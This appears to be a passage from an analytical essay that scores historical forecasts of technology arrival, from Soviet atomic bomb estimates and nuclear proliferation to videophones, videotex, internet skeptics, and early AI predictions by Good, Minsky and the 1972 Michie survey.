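After Hiroshima, American officials needed to know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this was a much easier question than forecasting AGI, because it concerned one country and a weapon whose workings the officials already knew. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than nearly everyone had expected.

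| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected wait or date | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 7–10 years at a peacetime pace | 0.4–0.6 |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard | Perhaps 6 years | 0.6 |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years, more likely 20 | 0.2 |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years | 1.9 |
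| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 0.7 |
| 1 May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 years | At most 0.3 |
| 6 July 1948 | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Most probably mid-1953 | 0.2 |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 0.4 |

Groves also gave Congress a range of 5 to 20 years in October 1945, so he offered three different ranges in about two months. Quoting only the "twenty years" makes him look more certain than he was. Compton hedged too, but in the wrong direction. He told a reporter that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

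The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became "more precise but less accurate" with more analysis, Steury concludes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. The director's memorandum to President Truman the next summer, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948), gave mid-1950 as "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

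The analysts repeated their forecast of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, found that they repeated it again on 20 September, after the test and shortly before Truman announced it. Timing ratios don't help when forecasters keep repeating the same date. The ratio is about 0.004 for the August report and 0.2 for the July 1948 memorandum, although both gave the same date. The error in years is a fairer measure, and it was nearly four years each time.

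In October 1949 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that his agency had been off by only "a few months". That made sense only when counting from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had thought remotely possible. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate of mid-1953. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written a week later, also opened by comparing the test with the earliest date.

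### Why the estimates were too late

The analysts relied heavily on estimates of uranium supply. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply, a secret he could not share with most other forecasters. American ore could be half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1–2%. CIA analysts inferred from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets would run short. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

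They did have a good clue. From late 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, where it helps to extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers later confirmed that it was going to a Soviet uranium plant. Thirty tons of calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal each month.

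In June 1947 the analysts noted that this much calcium suggested two large reactors, but they dismissed the idea because the Soviets' estimated uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. The calcium was evidence that the reserve estimate was too low. The analysts still gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb, four months after the first Soviet test actually took place. This was their most accurate date, but they abandoned it before the end of 1947.

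The CIA also misjudged the effect of espionage. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed the Soviets details of the American design, but as late as July 1950 the CIA did not believe that this had helped them. Burr estimates that it saved them a year or two. Without the spies, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still roughly two or three years before mid-1953, so spying can explain at most about half the error.

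The Americans also misjudged Soviet industry. According to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*, Groves asked business leaders in 1945 how long the Soviets would need to copy the American plants. A DuPont official thought they would never manage it, recalling that when he built an ammonia plant in Moscow, the workers let the machinery "pound itself to death". The vice-president of Union Carbide said they would need ten years to copy the plant that separated uranium by forcing gas through fine barriers. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that the Soviets would need a decade even with complete American blueprints, which he said would weigh more than 230 tons.

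One of these businessmen gave Groves a much better estimate. Walter Carpenter, president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, said in June 1945 that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant if they had the basic plans. That meant mid-1949 to mid-1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Carpenter had estimated the time for the route the Soviets took. When a rival will succeed depends on the quickest route, but Groves let the difficulty of slower routes lengthen his estimate.

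The physicists' forecasts were closer, but Gordin doubts that the physicists reasoned better. They knew the Soviet scientists and rightly thought them capable of solving the physics, but they underestimated the difficulties with uranium and heavy industry, which slowed the project most. Almost nobody considered that Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first and strip factories from Eastern Europe to build it. The physicists missed this too, which partly offset their underestimate of the difficulties.

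Gordin also warns against giving much weight to the number of people who said "five years". Some meant five years to learn how to make a bomb, others to build a working reactor, carry out a first test or build a stockpile, and few specified which. Many also said five years in 1945 and again in 1947 and 1949, without shortening the estimate as time passed. Officials became more confident because the forecasters agreed, but the reasoning behind the forecasts did not justify that confidence.

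### What the surprise did to the hydrogen bomb decision

One part of the American government had prepared to detect a Soviet test without relying on the estimates. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, was among its advocates, hoping to avoid what he called an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The network was operating by the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust, setting off the system's 112th alert. Natural events had caused the previous 111. Truman had a report of the contamination six days later, according to Burr (2019) in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*.

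The United States detected the test promptly, but no one had planned a response. Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller immediately began pressing for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to answer the loss of the monopoly, according to Restricted Data's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021). The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously hoped to avoid developing it. On 31 January 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with his three-man committee on the hydrogen bomb. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when everyone nodded, he told them to go ahead.

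Oxford University Press's account of the decision describes other pressures on Truman besides the Soviet test, including Mao's victory in China and the news, days before the meeting, that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. Those pressures would have remained even if officials had predicted the date of the Soviet test exactly, and they might well have chosen to build the hydrogen bomb anyway.

The surprise had more effect on how they made the decision. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that Truman never saw a serious alternative. Two of the advisers, Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, since existing equipment could probably detect any test that broke the pledge. Nobody asked them to elaborate, and no official studied the idea. A government that had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949 could have examined such proposals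 beforehand. Instead, the debate lasted four months, and Truman's insistence on secrecy limited it to a handful of people.

Some officials had overestimated how long the Soviets would need, and they now underestimated how much time the United States had. Strauss thought Truman's decision had come "in the very nick of time". The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up safely. The essay accepts York's technical case but doubts that any president who waited could have survived politically.

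### Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons

Forecasts of how many countries would build the bomb erred in the opposite direction. On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban. Kennedy said that without an agreement there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to the news digest Realtime1960s. In the same answer, he imagined a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear powers (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

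Four countries had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke. China tested one in 1964, Israel is widely believed to have had one before 1970, and India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, so the total for 1975 was six or seven. Nine countries have them today. Kennedy was right that the weapons would spread, but the timing ratio for his forecast of ten nuclear powers is already above 8.

That score is unfair to Kennedy, because he had said that an agreement to ban nuclear tests might prevent the outcome. Five months after his forecast, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. This was only part of the agreement he had described, so nobody can know exactly what his forecast implied for the world that followed.

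The forecast may still have been too high from the start, because many countries that could build a bomb did not want one. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz set out what six countries or regions would need to make atomic weapons: the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina or a group of South American states, Sweden, and Switzerland. Only the first three made them, so counting all six as future nuclear powers would have doubled the true number. Sweden worked on a bomb for years and then gave it up.

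A rival explanation is that the forecast failed because governments took it seriously. They feared the world Kennedy described and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which may have kept the number of nuclear-armed countries down. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they receive access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

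The dates are evidence against the simplest version of this story. The United Nations General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, before Kennedy's warning, and the treaty came into force only in March 1970. By then there were five or six nuclear powers, rather than the ten he had feared for that year. The treaty came too late to have caused much of the difference, though the negotiations and American promises to defend allies may have contributed.

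The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more plausible explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons after 1970, when it took effect. South Korea was secretly working towards a bomb when it ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, and it later gave up the programme. But joining was voluntary, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed, all acquired nuclear weapons. If the countries that most wanted a bomb stayed out, few members would have built one even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind.

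Kennedy's number was probably too high even for a world without the treaty, and the treaty helped keep the real number lower still. It is impossible to measure how much of the gap between forecast and outcome came from his overestimate and how much from the treaty, because no one can observe a world without it. Kennedy was also arguing for the test ban when he gave the forecast, which gave him a reason to mention the upper end of what he feared.

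### Reactors and fusion power

Official forecasts of civilian nuclear power missed by a similar margin, and no comparable treaty explains the miss. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Even the whole world has never had 500. Because the United States still hasn't reached 1,000, the forecast's timing ratio is already about 2.

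Reactors had been supplying electricity since the 1950s, so the forecast concerned mass adoption of a technology that already worked. Planners had seen American electricity use double about every ten years. At that rate, demand would have grown more than sixfold from 1973 to 2000, but after the oil crisis of 1973 it only doubled. Slower demand growth therefore explains a factor of about three in a shortfall of nearly a factor of ten. Building costs also rose sharply, and utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had already stopped when the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made matters worse.

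Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, has an even longer record of missed dates. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. That may have looked cautious at the time, because fission had gone from discovery to powering a public grid in under sixteen years, and the hydrogen bomb had already shown that fusion worked.

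Bhabha's ratio depends on which milestone counts as fulfilling his forecast. A European experimental reactor produced more than a million watts of fusion power in 1991, which gives a ratio of 1.8. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to the target, which gives a ratio of 3.4, although running the lasers took roughly a hundred times as much energy as the pellet released. Bhabha said that controlled fusion would solve the world's energy problems for ever, so he evidently had power stations in mind. No power station runs on fusion yet, so by that standard his ratio is already above 3.5.

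Defenders of fusion reply that the dates depended on funding that governments never provided. An American government plan of 1976 explicitly projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with the greatest useful effort, later dates with smaller budgets, and no reactor at the lowest level of funding. Spending later fell below even that level, so the 1990 date was never tested under the conditions it assumed. This defence is weaker for Bhabha, whose forecast of two decades did not mention a budget.

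## Forecasts of personal computing and the internet

In 1975 Gordon Bell, who ran research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, forecast that a shared computer costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, judged that price accurate. But Bell had not foreseen that mass production would push prices even lower, or that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year.

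A consumer product has four arrival dates that matter: when it is first demonstrated, when ordinary customers can afford it, when it comes into mass use, and when it changes how firms and workers operate. The same forecast can have a different timing ratio for each.

### The video telephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, exhibited its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it also opened public booths in three cities and charged $16 to $27 for three minutes, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Only about 70 people used them in the first six months, as PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* recounts, and the booths were gone by 1968.

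In June 1970, AT&T tried again in Pittsburgh with a set for homes and offices. Company officials forecast 100,000 subscribers nationwide by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends reports a lower forecast for 1975, 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but also gives a million for 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, and in 1973 AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationally.

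The table compares the forecast of a million by 1980, which allowed ten years, with four events that could count as the arrival of video calling.

| Meaning of arrival | Event | Year | Wait from 1970 ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | AT&T exhibits the Picturephone | 1964 | None, since it came before the forecast |
| Affordable product | Skype offers free video calls between home computers | 2006 | 3.6 |
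| Mass use | Apple builds video calling into the iPhone | About 2010 | 4.0 |
| Economic effect | Employers replace offices and business travel with video meetings during the pandemic | 2020 | 5.0 |

A million subscribers would have been little more than 1% of American households in 1980, so the fairest test is when the first few million people could afford video calls. That gives a ratio of about 3.6. The dates for mass use and economic effect are rougher, because many iPhone owners never made a video call and some firms held video meetings long before 2020. By that year, though, a historian at Carnegie Mellon University could describe FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as "easily accessible" (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*).

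After the poor start in Pittsburgh, AT&T conceded that homes would probably not make general use of the Picturephone until the 1990s. If it said so in 1971 and meant 1990, it forecast a wait of 19 years. Dating mass use of video calling to 2010 makes the actual wait 39 years, or about 2 times the forecast. AT&T was right to move its forecast later, but on the ratio scale it moved only about half as far as it needed to.

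The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov did better with much less information. In a 1964 *New York Times* piece imagining the world of 2014, he wrote that "you will see as well as hear the person you telephone". Video calling was in mass use by 2010, which gives him a ratio of 0.9. Gizmodo points out that a generous reader can credit him with predicting Skype, while a sceptic can reply that video telephones were a cliché by 1964 and that he left out the internet. He also wrote about 2014 because he was imagining a World's Fair fifty years later, not because he had estimated when video calls would arrive.

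NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* puts the cost of AT&T's Picturephone mistake at $500 million, or about $4.5 billion in 2022 money. Michael Noll, who had done market research at AT&T, thought the company could have seen the failure coming. In *Anatomy of a failure*, he called the Picturephone a technical success that failed in the market. He argued that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure, because most people found an ordinary call sufficient. When he asked lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the other person on a call, but hardly anyone wanted to be seen. He also believed that once senior managers had committed to a product, their staff reported only the favourable research.

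Noll's point about biased research is persuasive, but he was too quick to dismiss cost. People took up video calls once the calls were free and ran on devices they already owned. The early Picturephone also had too few subscribers, a problem that better engineering could not fix. Bell and Gray cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value to each subscriber grows with the number of subscribers. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh and no long-distance service, each customer could call only 32 others.

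Picturephone's failure led some observers to make the opposite mistake and underestimate video calling. When AT&T brought out a $1,500 videophone in 1992, Noll doubted that people had changed enough to want it. He was right about that product, which flopped. But some years after 2000, Invention & Technology still called video calls over the internet "a niche product at best" and said that Picturephone "always will be" the technology of the future.

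AT&T still believed in the idea and launched another videophone in 2000. NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* quotes the historian Kenneth Lipartito as saying that when a bold project fails, others "continue along the same road". AT&T lost a great deal of money and several products because of the missed dates, but the company and its rivals tried again.

### Licklider, Baran and the idea of a networked home

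The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a network of interactive computers before anyone built one. In 1957 he tracked his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers take over this clerical work while people set the goals and judge the results. Licklider envisaged a "thinking center" in 10 or 15 years' time that would combine the functions of a library and a shared computer. Fast lines would connect such centres to each other, and leased wires would connect them to their users.

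The network arrived on time or early. Engineers made the first connections of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, in late 1969, which gives a ratio between 0.6 and 1. The library took much longer. Licklider thought storing even a fair part of the technical literature would cost billions of dollars unless things changed a great deal, so he expected computers to help people find, deliver and return printed books. Ordinary people could not search anything like a library from home until the web spread in the mid-1990s. By that test, the ratio is 2.3 to 3.5.

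Licklider also mentioned an air force study group that expected machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser lists this among the more conservative statements of the period. The range is too wide to score, since it allows such machines to arrive in any year from 1975 to 2465. Either way, Licklider thought the research was worth starting at once, because the years of partnership would be extraordinarily creative.

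Paul Baran was one of the inventors of packet switching, in which a network breaks data into blocks and sends each one separately. He also helped found the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. There he studied how the ARPANET might change everyday life if the public could use it, according to Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011). The institute's *Forecasting the Internet* celebrates his 1971 descriptions of shopping, banking and getting the news from home.

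By then many people shared that vision. In December 1971 the AI researcher John McCarthy began his essay *The Home Information Terminal* by remarking that "[v]isionaries have often proposed" putting such terminals in homes. Baran went further by estimating the market's timing and size. In 1970 he sent out a questionnaire about thirty possible services, and he published the results in *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975). He expected the industry to start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year.

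Baran's subject was broadband, which few American homes could buy before about 1997. By that standard, the ratio is 2.7. His starting date was almost exact if services that sent text over telephone lines count, because CompuServe and The Source opened to American home users in 1979.

Baran's forecast of $20 billion a year was much too high for the period he was studying. The Institute for the Future catalogues his December 1971 report under a title that covers 1970 to 1990. According to *The Market for New Residential Services* (Carey, 1991), about a million American households subscribed to a commercial online information service in December 1990. Each would have had to spend $20,000 a year to reach Baran's figure.

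### Videotex: the right date for the wrong system

The services Carey counted were called videotex. They sent pages of text and simple graphics to a television or special terminal, and users could send requests back. A related system, teletext, was one-way.

In a 1982 study for the National Science Foundation, the Institute for the Future estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. The *New York Times* reported the estimate that June in a story reposted as *Technology Could Transform* (2012). In 1983 only 9% of households had a home computer and fewer than 1% had two-way cable television, according to *Information Technologies in the Home*.

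Videotex never became common in the United States. But in August 2000 the Census Bureau found that 41.5% of American households had internet access, so if the internet counts as videotex, the timing ratio is almost exactly 1.

Whether the videotex forecast came true depends on how videotex is defined. The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present* notes that Americans did get videotex if it is defined as the marriage of communications and computing. In 1982, however, "two-way" meant that a household could exchange messages with a large company that supplied the content, whereas on the internet anybody could publish to everybody else. The essay rates the study's social predictions "KINDA".

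The Pew Research Center judges the study more favorably, finding that it correctly described home working, shopping, electronic banking, music on demand and custom news bulletins. Pew also lists misses, including routine electronic referendums and an end to the two-party system. The forecast could have helped a city planner who wanted to know whether people would work from home, but it would have misled an engineer choosing which terminals to build, because it named the wrong system.

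The study's forecasts for earlier dates suggest that its forecast for 2000 succeeded partly by luck. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reported the study's forecast that close to 40% of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s. The study also expected two-way cable to grow from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to *Two-way cable growth forecast* (Library Systems Newsletter, 1982). Teletext failed, and at the end of 1990 there were still only a million videotex subscribers. A reasonable observer that year would have expected the forecast for 2000 to fail too. The web, which the study had not described, made that forecast come true in the last few years of the decade.

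Companies in the industry had been even more optimistic. In the early 1980s they forecast that between 4 million and 25 million American households would subscribe to videotex by 1990, which was 4 to 25 times the number that did. If internet connections are counted instead, the country passed 25 million households in about 1998. For a forecast made in 1982, that is about 16 years instead of 8, a ratio of 2.

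Firms that invested on the strength of these dates lost their money. The newspaper group Knight-Ridder closed its Viewtron service in 1986 after spending about $50 million, and Carey records that most of the decade's information services failed. Their owners had correctly expected people to read news and shop on a screen at home, but few still had a service running when people began to do so.

Videotex was a great success in France. Feenberg's *From Information to Communication* points out that the French system, Teletel, used no technology that other countries lacked, and credits social inventions. In the United States, firms could not agree on a standard. Library Technology Guides reported in August 1982 that one industry participant expected only local trials until somebody set one, and that Federal Communications Commission officials would not speculate about whether the commission would.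 Pew names the lack of common standards, along with slow speeds, as the biggest obstacle. The timing of videotex in the United States therefore depended partly on a decision that officials had not made.

The study also warned about privacy. It predicted that the new systems would carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what people liked and did, and said that policymakers would have to deal with the problem soon. In 1984 Congress protected cable subscribers' personal data, but the law was written for cable companies and did little for people who later used the web. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission was still asking Congress for a general law on online privacy. The failure of videotex may have made the matter seem less urgent, but businesses' opposition to regulation explains the delay at least as well.

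### Paper, pocket computers and groceries

Forecasts of the paperless office looked wrong in direction for about 25 years. Quartz traces the idea to a 1975 article in *BusinessWeek*. One consultant quoted in the article expected paper use for records and correspondence to be falling by 1980, and most record-keeping to be electronic by 1990. Quartz overstates the article when it summarises it as saying that computers would eliminate office paper within a decade.

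Instead, offices used more paper throughout the 1990s because printers became cheap and people printed their email. Consumption fell substantially only after mobile devices and online storage spread in the 2010s. If the decline began in about 2010, the consultant's first date has a ratio of 7. Quartz calls the paperless forecast "directionally correct", which is true of the decline. But most offices still use some paper, so the stronger forecast, that computers would eliminate it by 1985, already has a ratio above 5.

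Bell and Gray avoided this mistake in 1997. They admitted that they knew of no technology that could threaten paper's broad use, and they allowed up to fifty years for it to disappear from storage and transmission. Bell had noticed that his own forecasts were too early for software and too cautious about hardware, and their other dates fit this pattern. They expected a single home connection for telephone, video, television and data in 2010, which was about right. They expected computers that obeyed spoken commands in 2001, but Apple did not put Siri on the iPhone until 2011. That was 14 years after the forecast instead of four, a ratio of about 3.5.

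Bill Gates's "wallet PC" shows that a forecast can look well timed without having a date. In *The Road Ahead*, published in 1995, Gates, then head of Microsoft, described a wallet-sized computer that would handle email and schedules, store photographs and use satellite signals to show its owner's position. Apple released the iPhone twelve years later and added satellite positioning in 2008. Quartz says that Gates's timing was "somewhat off", but it cites no date from him, so his timing can't be scored. Microsoft gained little from seeing the product so early. It was selling software for pocket computers by 1996, but Apple and Google took most of the market.

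The American online grocer Webvan began deliveries around San Francisco in 1999. That July, it ordered $1 billion worth of automated warehouses so that it could enter 26 more markets in about three years. The plan relied on an implicit forecast that very large numbers of people would be buying groceries online by about 2002. Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001 after losing about $800 million. Online grocery shopping became ordinary for Americans during the pandemic in 2020, about 21 years after the order rather than three, so the implied ratio of actual to forecast time is about 7.

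Webvan's business model contributed to its failure along with its timing. At about the same time, the British supermarket chain Tesco reported that its online grocery business was profitable. Tesco's staff picked orders from the shelves of existing shops, so the company could start with few customers and expand as demand grew. Webvan's warehouses needed many orders from the beginning, so the company could not survive a timing error of a few years. Its failure did not permanently discredit online grocery delivery, since Amazon started delivering groceries in Seattle in 2007 with former Webvan executives among the managers.

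### Stoll and Krugman dismiss the internet

In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, known for tracking down a computer hacker, published a *Newsweek* article called "The Internet? Bah!" He wrote that "[n]o online database will replace your daily newspaper" and thought online shopping was a bad idea, partly because customers had no reliable way to pay. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July.

Stoll gave no date, so he was disputing the direction of change rather than its timing, as Newcomb had with flight. Quartz judges all his claims wrong, which is too harsh. No CD-ROM has replaced a competent teacher, as Stoll predicted, and he was right that the internet would be full of unreliable information. Even his claim about newspapers held up for a while, because the collapse in circulation that Quartz describes came after 2000. His mistake was to treat faults that engineers and businesses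 were already working on, such as insecure payments, as permanent.

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

Krugman's claim about growth is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. Quartz gives about 14 million internet users in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and nearly 2 billion in 2010. Growth therefore slowed drastically, from an average of about 59% a year up to 2000 to about 19% a year afterwards. But any technology's percentage growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt it, and the average number of new users per year more than tripled, from about 50 million to more than 160 million. Krugman's reason for expecting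 a slowdown was wrong, since much of the growth came from people talking to each other.

His comparison with the fax machine had proved wrong by 2005, the deadline he set. Online sellers had already changed how people bought books, music and travel, and advertisers were moving their money to search engines. Economists could still argue about how much the internet alone had added to output, because firms were also buying faster computers and better software in those years.

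A newspaper owner or retailer who believed Stoll or Krugman might have lost time, but it is hard to show that anybody delayed an investment because of them, and no one can point to lasting damage to either man's reputation. Stoll later called his article a "howler" and won some affection for admitting it. Krugman, who had compared the internet to a fax machine in 1998, also conceded that he had been wrong and said he had been trying to be provocative. He became a *New York Times* columnist in 2000 and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2008.

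## Forecasts of artificial intelligence from 1957 to 2020

In 1957, Herbert Simon gave his date for computer chess, which he did not publicly correct until 1994. Irving John Good, a British mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, published four forecasts of machine intelligence in eleven years, repeatedly changing the date but keeping the direction the same.

### Good's four dates

In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected people to use the machine to design a better one, and called the result an "explosion", after which machines would handle all the problems of science. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as between $50 million and $5 billion.

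Three years later Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser, who collected these statements, found that by 1970 Good expected the machine in 1994, give or take ten years.

| Year of forecast | Event | Date given | Forecast wait | Timing ratio by December 2026 |
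|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 years | About 3.2, if the chatbots of 2022 count |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years | At least 4.0 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000, more likely than not | At most 36 years | At least 1.7 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984–2004) | 24 years | At least 2.3 |

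Good changed his dates before any of them had passed, since even his 1959 range did not begin until 1972. He was probably responding to the slow pace of the work. Between 1962 and 1970, he moved his central date 16 years later, to 1994, though only 8 years had gone by. The revision was in the right direction, but the new wait was still less than half as long as needed. The 1994 date is consistent with the 1965 forecast because it fell within the century.

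Good's confidence hardly changed. In 1959 the longest wait he allowed was 2.25 times the shortest, and in 1970 it was 2.4 times. He had added 16 years to his date, which was good reason to widen the range more. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of 2004, the last year of his 1970 range.

Good (1970) did not think an uncertain date was a reason to wait. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he proposed starting an association to deal with the machine's dangers. Nothing seems to have come of it.

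### How many researchers were optimistic?

Marvin Minsky's best-documented forecast, from 1967, was that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the timing ratio is at least 2. Minsky, who died in 2016, had been more careful in 1961. At 33, he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "[w]ithin our lifetime".

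Simon, Minsky and Good are the forecasters whom later writers quote. John McCarthy probably agreed with them at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

Other scientists did not believe these claims at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that existing computers could read print faster than people if somebody programmed them properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Two years later, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

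The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a survey from 1972. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had been Good's close friend at Bletchley Park, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer in 1972 | Share | What has happened since |
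|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Deadline passed in 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Deadline passed in 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | Right so far |

In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) used these answers to dispute the claim that early AI researchers were all wildly optimistic. The median answer was fifty years, while the median in most later surveys was thirty to forty. By her count the survey had 63 respondents, and the largest collection of forecasts she knew of had only eleven others from before 1980, so the famous quotations are the outliers where they disagree with the survey.

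Her argument has two weaknesses. First, Michie seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50. If each answer stands for a range of years, as in the table, the median could be any year from 1992 to 2022. Second, by 1972 the field had seen fifteen years of slow progress, and the same people might have named much earlier dates if asked in 1960.

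Researchers could also be hopeful about products while expecting human-level machines to take a long time. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked AI experts when various products would reach the market. They described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought but also reported a strong mood of optimism. So extreme optimism about human-level AI was common among the field's founders, but by 1972 only a minority of the people working around them shared it.

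### The funding cuts of 1966 to 1974

The first large cut followed a promise about translation. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the team had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, said machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages in five years, perhaps three.

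The US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian technical documents in 1970, 16 years after Dostert's five-year forecast, which gives a ratio of 3.2. Free translation on the web reached the general public in 1997, after 43 years, a ratio of 8.6.

By 1964 the agencies paying for this research wanted to know what it had achieved, so they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce. Its 1966 report found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect." According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects. This slightly overstates the cuts, since the Air Force was using Systran four years later, but American research in the field shrank drastically for more than a decade.

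The missed promise clearly played a part. ALPAC printed recent translations and invited readers to compare them with the 1954 samples, which were easier to read because the Georgetown team had picked simple sentences. But the committee also found that the government had plenty of human translators, and that correcting a machine's output could cost more than having a person translate the whole text. Those findings would have counted against the research even if Dostert had never named a date. Pierce had also been sceptical of AI researchers' promises for years before he chaired the committee.

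In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, he complained that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised." He wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical uses instead of robots, and was especially critical of Michie's work. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

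Lighthill's own words make this the clearest case of damage from missed promises, but AI would probably have lost some funding anyway. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, points out that government money for foundational research was declining in both Britain and the United States, and that academics in general were turning to private companies. The cut also affected researchers who had not made the promises, since most of the researchers in Michie's survey expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years.

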